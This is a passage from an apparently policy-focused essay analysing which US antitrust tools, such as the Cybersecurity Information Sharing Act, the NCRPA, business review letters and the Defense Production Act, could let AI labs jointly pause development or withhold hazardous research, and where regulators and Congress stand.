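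| Instrument | What it gives the labs | Effect on private lawsuits | Would it cover withheld research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 cybersecurity policy statement | Reassurance from the Justice Department and the FTC about sharing technical threat data | None directly, though courts may find it persuasive | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging cyber threat data and defences | Blocks antitrust claims about the exchange while the Act is in force | Only confidentiality conditions on what labs share |
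| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment, and single rather than triple damages for ventures that notify the government | Makes them less dangerous | The results of a joint project, but not each lab's separate research |
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the Department intends to challenge a specific plan | None directly | Yes, if the Department approves the plan |
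| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims for an agreement that the government sponsors | Gives the labs a defence in court | Possibly, if the government finds a national defence need |

In their 2014 statement, the agencies reassured companies that share information such as malware signatures. A lab could reasonably argue that a jailbreak is similar. But the agencies distinguished this material from sensitive commercial information such as prices, costs and strategic plans, and Mondaq doubts that the statement settles anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A promise to stay silent about a training method also differs from the information sharing the agencies had in mind.

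The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act offers stronger protection because Congress removed the antitrust liability itself. The Act protects companies that exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. The definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which might cover some jailbreaks. A company that shares an indicator can restrict how recipients use it or pass it on. The Act doesn't protect an agreement between two labs to withhold what each discovered by itself, and it doesn't permit competitors to exchange information about their future competitive plans.

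The Act's short duration is another weakness, especially for an agreement to keep a method secret for years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. Labs that rely on it have to check that a later extension covers the day they share something.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, or NCRPA, covers joint ventures for research, testing and the exchange of research information. It doesn't make them immune from antitrust liability, but courts must judge them under the rule of reason. If the participants have notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff recovers only actual damages. In the earlier numerical example, this would be enough for the lab to join the joint test. The government also publishes a notice of the venture, so outsiders learn that it exists, but not what it discovers.

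The NCRPA allows participants to keep their venture's results proprietary, but it excludes most restrictions on sharing inventions that came from outside the venture. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed a test for pathogen-design skills, they could agree to keep the test secret and still have the Act's protection. If they agreed to withhold training methods they had developed separately, the protection probably wouldn't apply. The protection also requires a contract, so an informal understanding between executives wouldn't qualify.

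Felstead proposes amending the NCRPA to cover development pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, time-limited and open to review. Congress could write a similar exception for hazardous research, but that exception would have to change the Act's exclusion for outside inventions. So an amendment written only for pauses wouldn't help labs that wanted to withhold papers.

A business review letter is the most flexible option. The companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 the Department told CyberPoint that it wouldn't challenge a platform for sharing data about cyberattacks. The process can be slow, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. Because the Department normally makes the request and its answer public, labs would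 have to describe the categories of research they meant to withhold rather than the methods. Publication would also let outsiders object.

The letter wouldn't protect them from state attorneys general, customers or researchers. The Department can also change its mind later.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors if it finds a possible direct threat to national defence. The companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power in 2020 to help companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods. Withholding a method for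 attacking power stations could arguably meet the test, but withholding a cheaper way to train chatbots could not. Labs would have to accept close government supervision, and an administration that has rejected a slowdown might not sponsor an agreement.

Felstead also wants the agencies to replace their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines had a "safety zone" for research collaborations that left at least three comparable independent efforts outside. If seven labs could build a frontier model, four could work together within the zone, but a fifth would leave only two outside. A safety zone like this suits joint testing, which a few labs can do without the others, but not an agreement to withhold a hazardous method, which works only if every lab that has the method joins. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests a simpler assurance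 that officials will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

Even the Law Reform Institute's proposed exemption might not cover withholding papers. Its draft protects labs that provide or exchange "information or assistance" to reduce a frontier risk. A lab could argue that withholding a paper is a form of assistance, but it would be safer for Congress to state that the exemption covers withholding and to define which hazards count as frontier risks.

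### Where the Justice Department, the FTC and Congress stand

The Justice Department has been the most receptive. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested in September that existing law can allow coordination on safety, and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The Department was considering new guidance, and Woodward mentioned the 2014 statement. This points towards approval for sharing information about threats rather than for a joint slowdown or a publication ban.

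Ferguson's remark suggests that the FTC won't support an exemption. But he dissented when the FTC withdrew the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he might accept new guidance without changing his view of an exemption.

The companies seem to want more than guidance. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption. On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

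Amodei's November essay relies more on legislation. The second part of his plan now has governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, whereas in September he described companies coordinating with government support. Labs that slow down because a law requires it don't need an antitrust waiver. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let them override state laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so a bill is more likely to come from the new Congress than the outgoing one. Its members will still have to decide whether to address publication, which Amodei's five principles don't directly restrict.

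### Which restrictions would need relief

A lab that withholds its own research doesn't need an exemption, and neither do several labs that each make the same decision independently. Nearly all the secrecy that has developed since 2019 is of these two kinds.

Labs probably don't need an antitrust exemption to keep a shared vulnerability confidential until they have fixed it, or to temporarily withhold the results of a joint test. Guidance would help cautious lawyers approve these arrangements, and labs with a formal joint project could file under the NCRPA. If Congress still wanted to protect such exchanges by statute, the cybersecurity law would be a reasonable model.

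A narrow, voluntary standard against publishing defined hazards is less certain. The labs should ask for a business review letter before they adopt it. If the standard only asks members to delay publication and consult independent reviewers, a favourable letter may be enough protection. Labs that wanted to penalise a member for publishing would need stronger protection, since penalties add to the legal risk. A government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act might work for hazards that threaten national security. Congress could also pass a law that prohibits publication of specific hazards, although the First Amendment would limit such a law.

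A joint promise to publish no training methods would need a broad exemption to be reasonably safe legally, and the arguments for an exemption don't justify one that broad. Each lab can already keep its methods secret on its own, and most of what the labs would withhold isn't dangerous. An agreement to suppress test results would also need an exemption, and the case for granting it is even weaker, because customers and governments use those results to judge how dangerous a model is.

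Labs that agree both to a pause and to silence about the related research would need antitrust relief mainly for the pause. They could put the two promises in separate agreements, so that a court could strike down the pause and leave a narrow restriction on hazardous publications in place.
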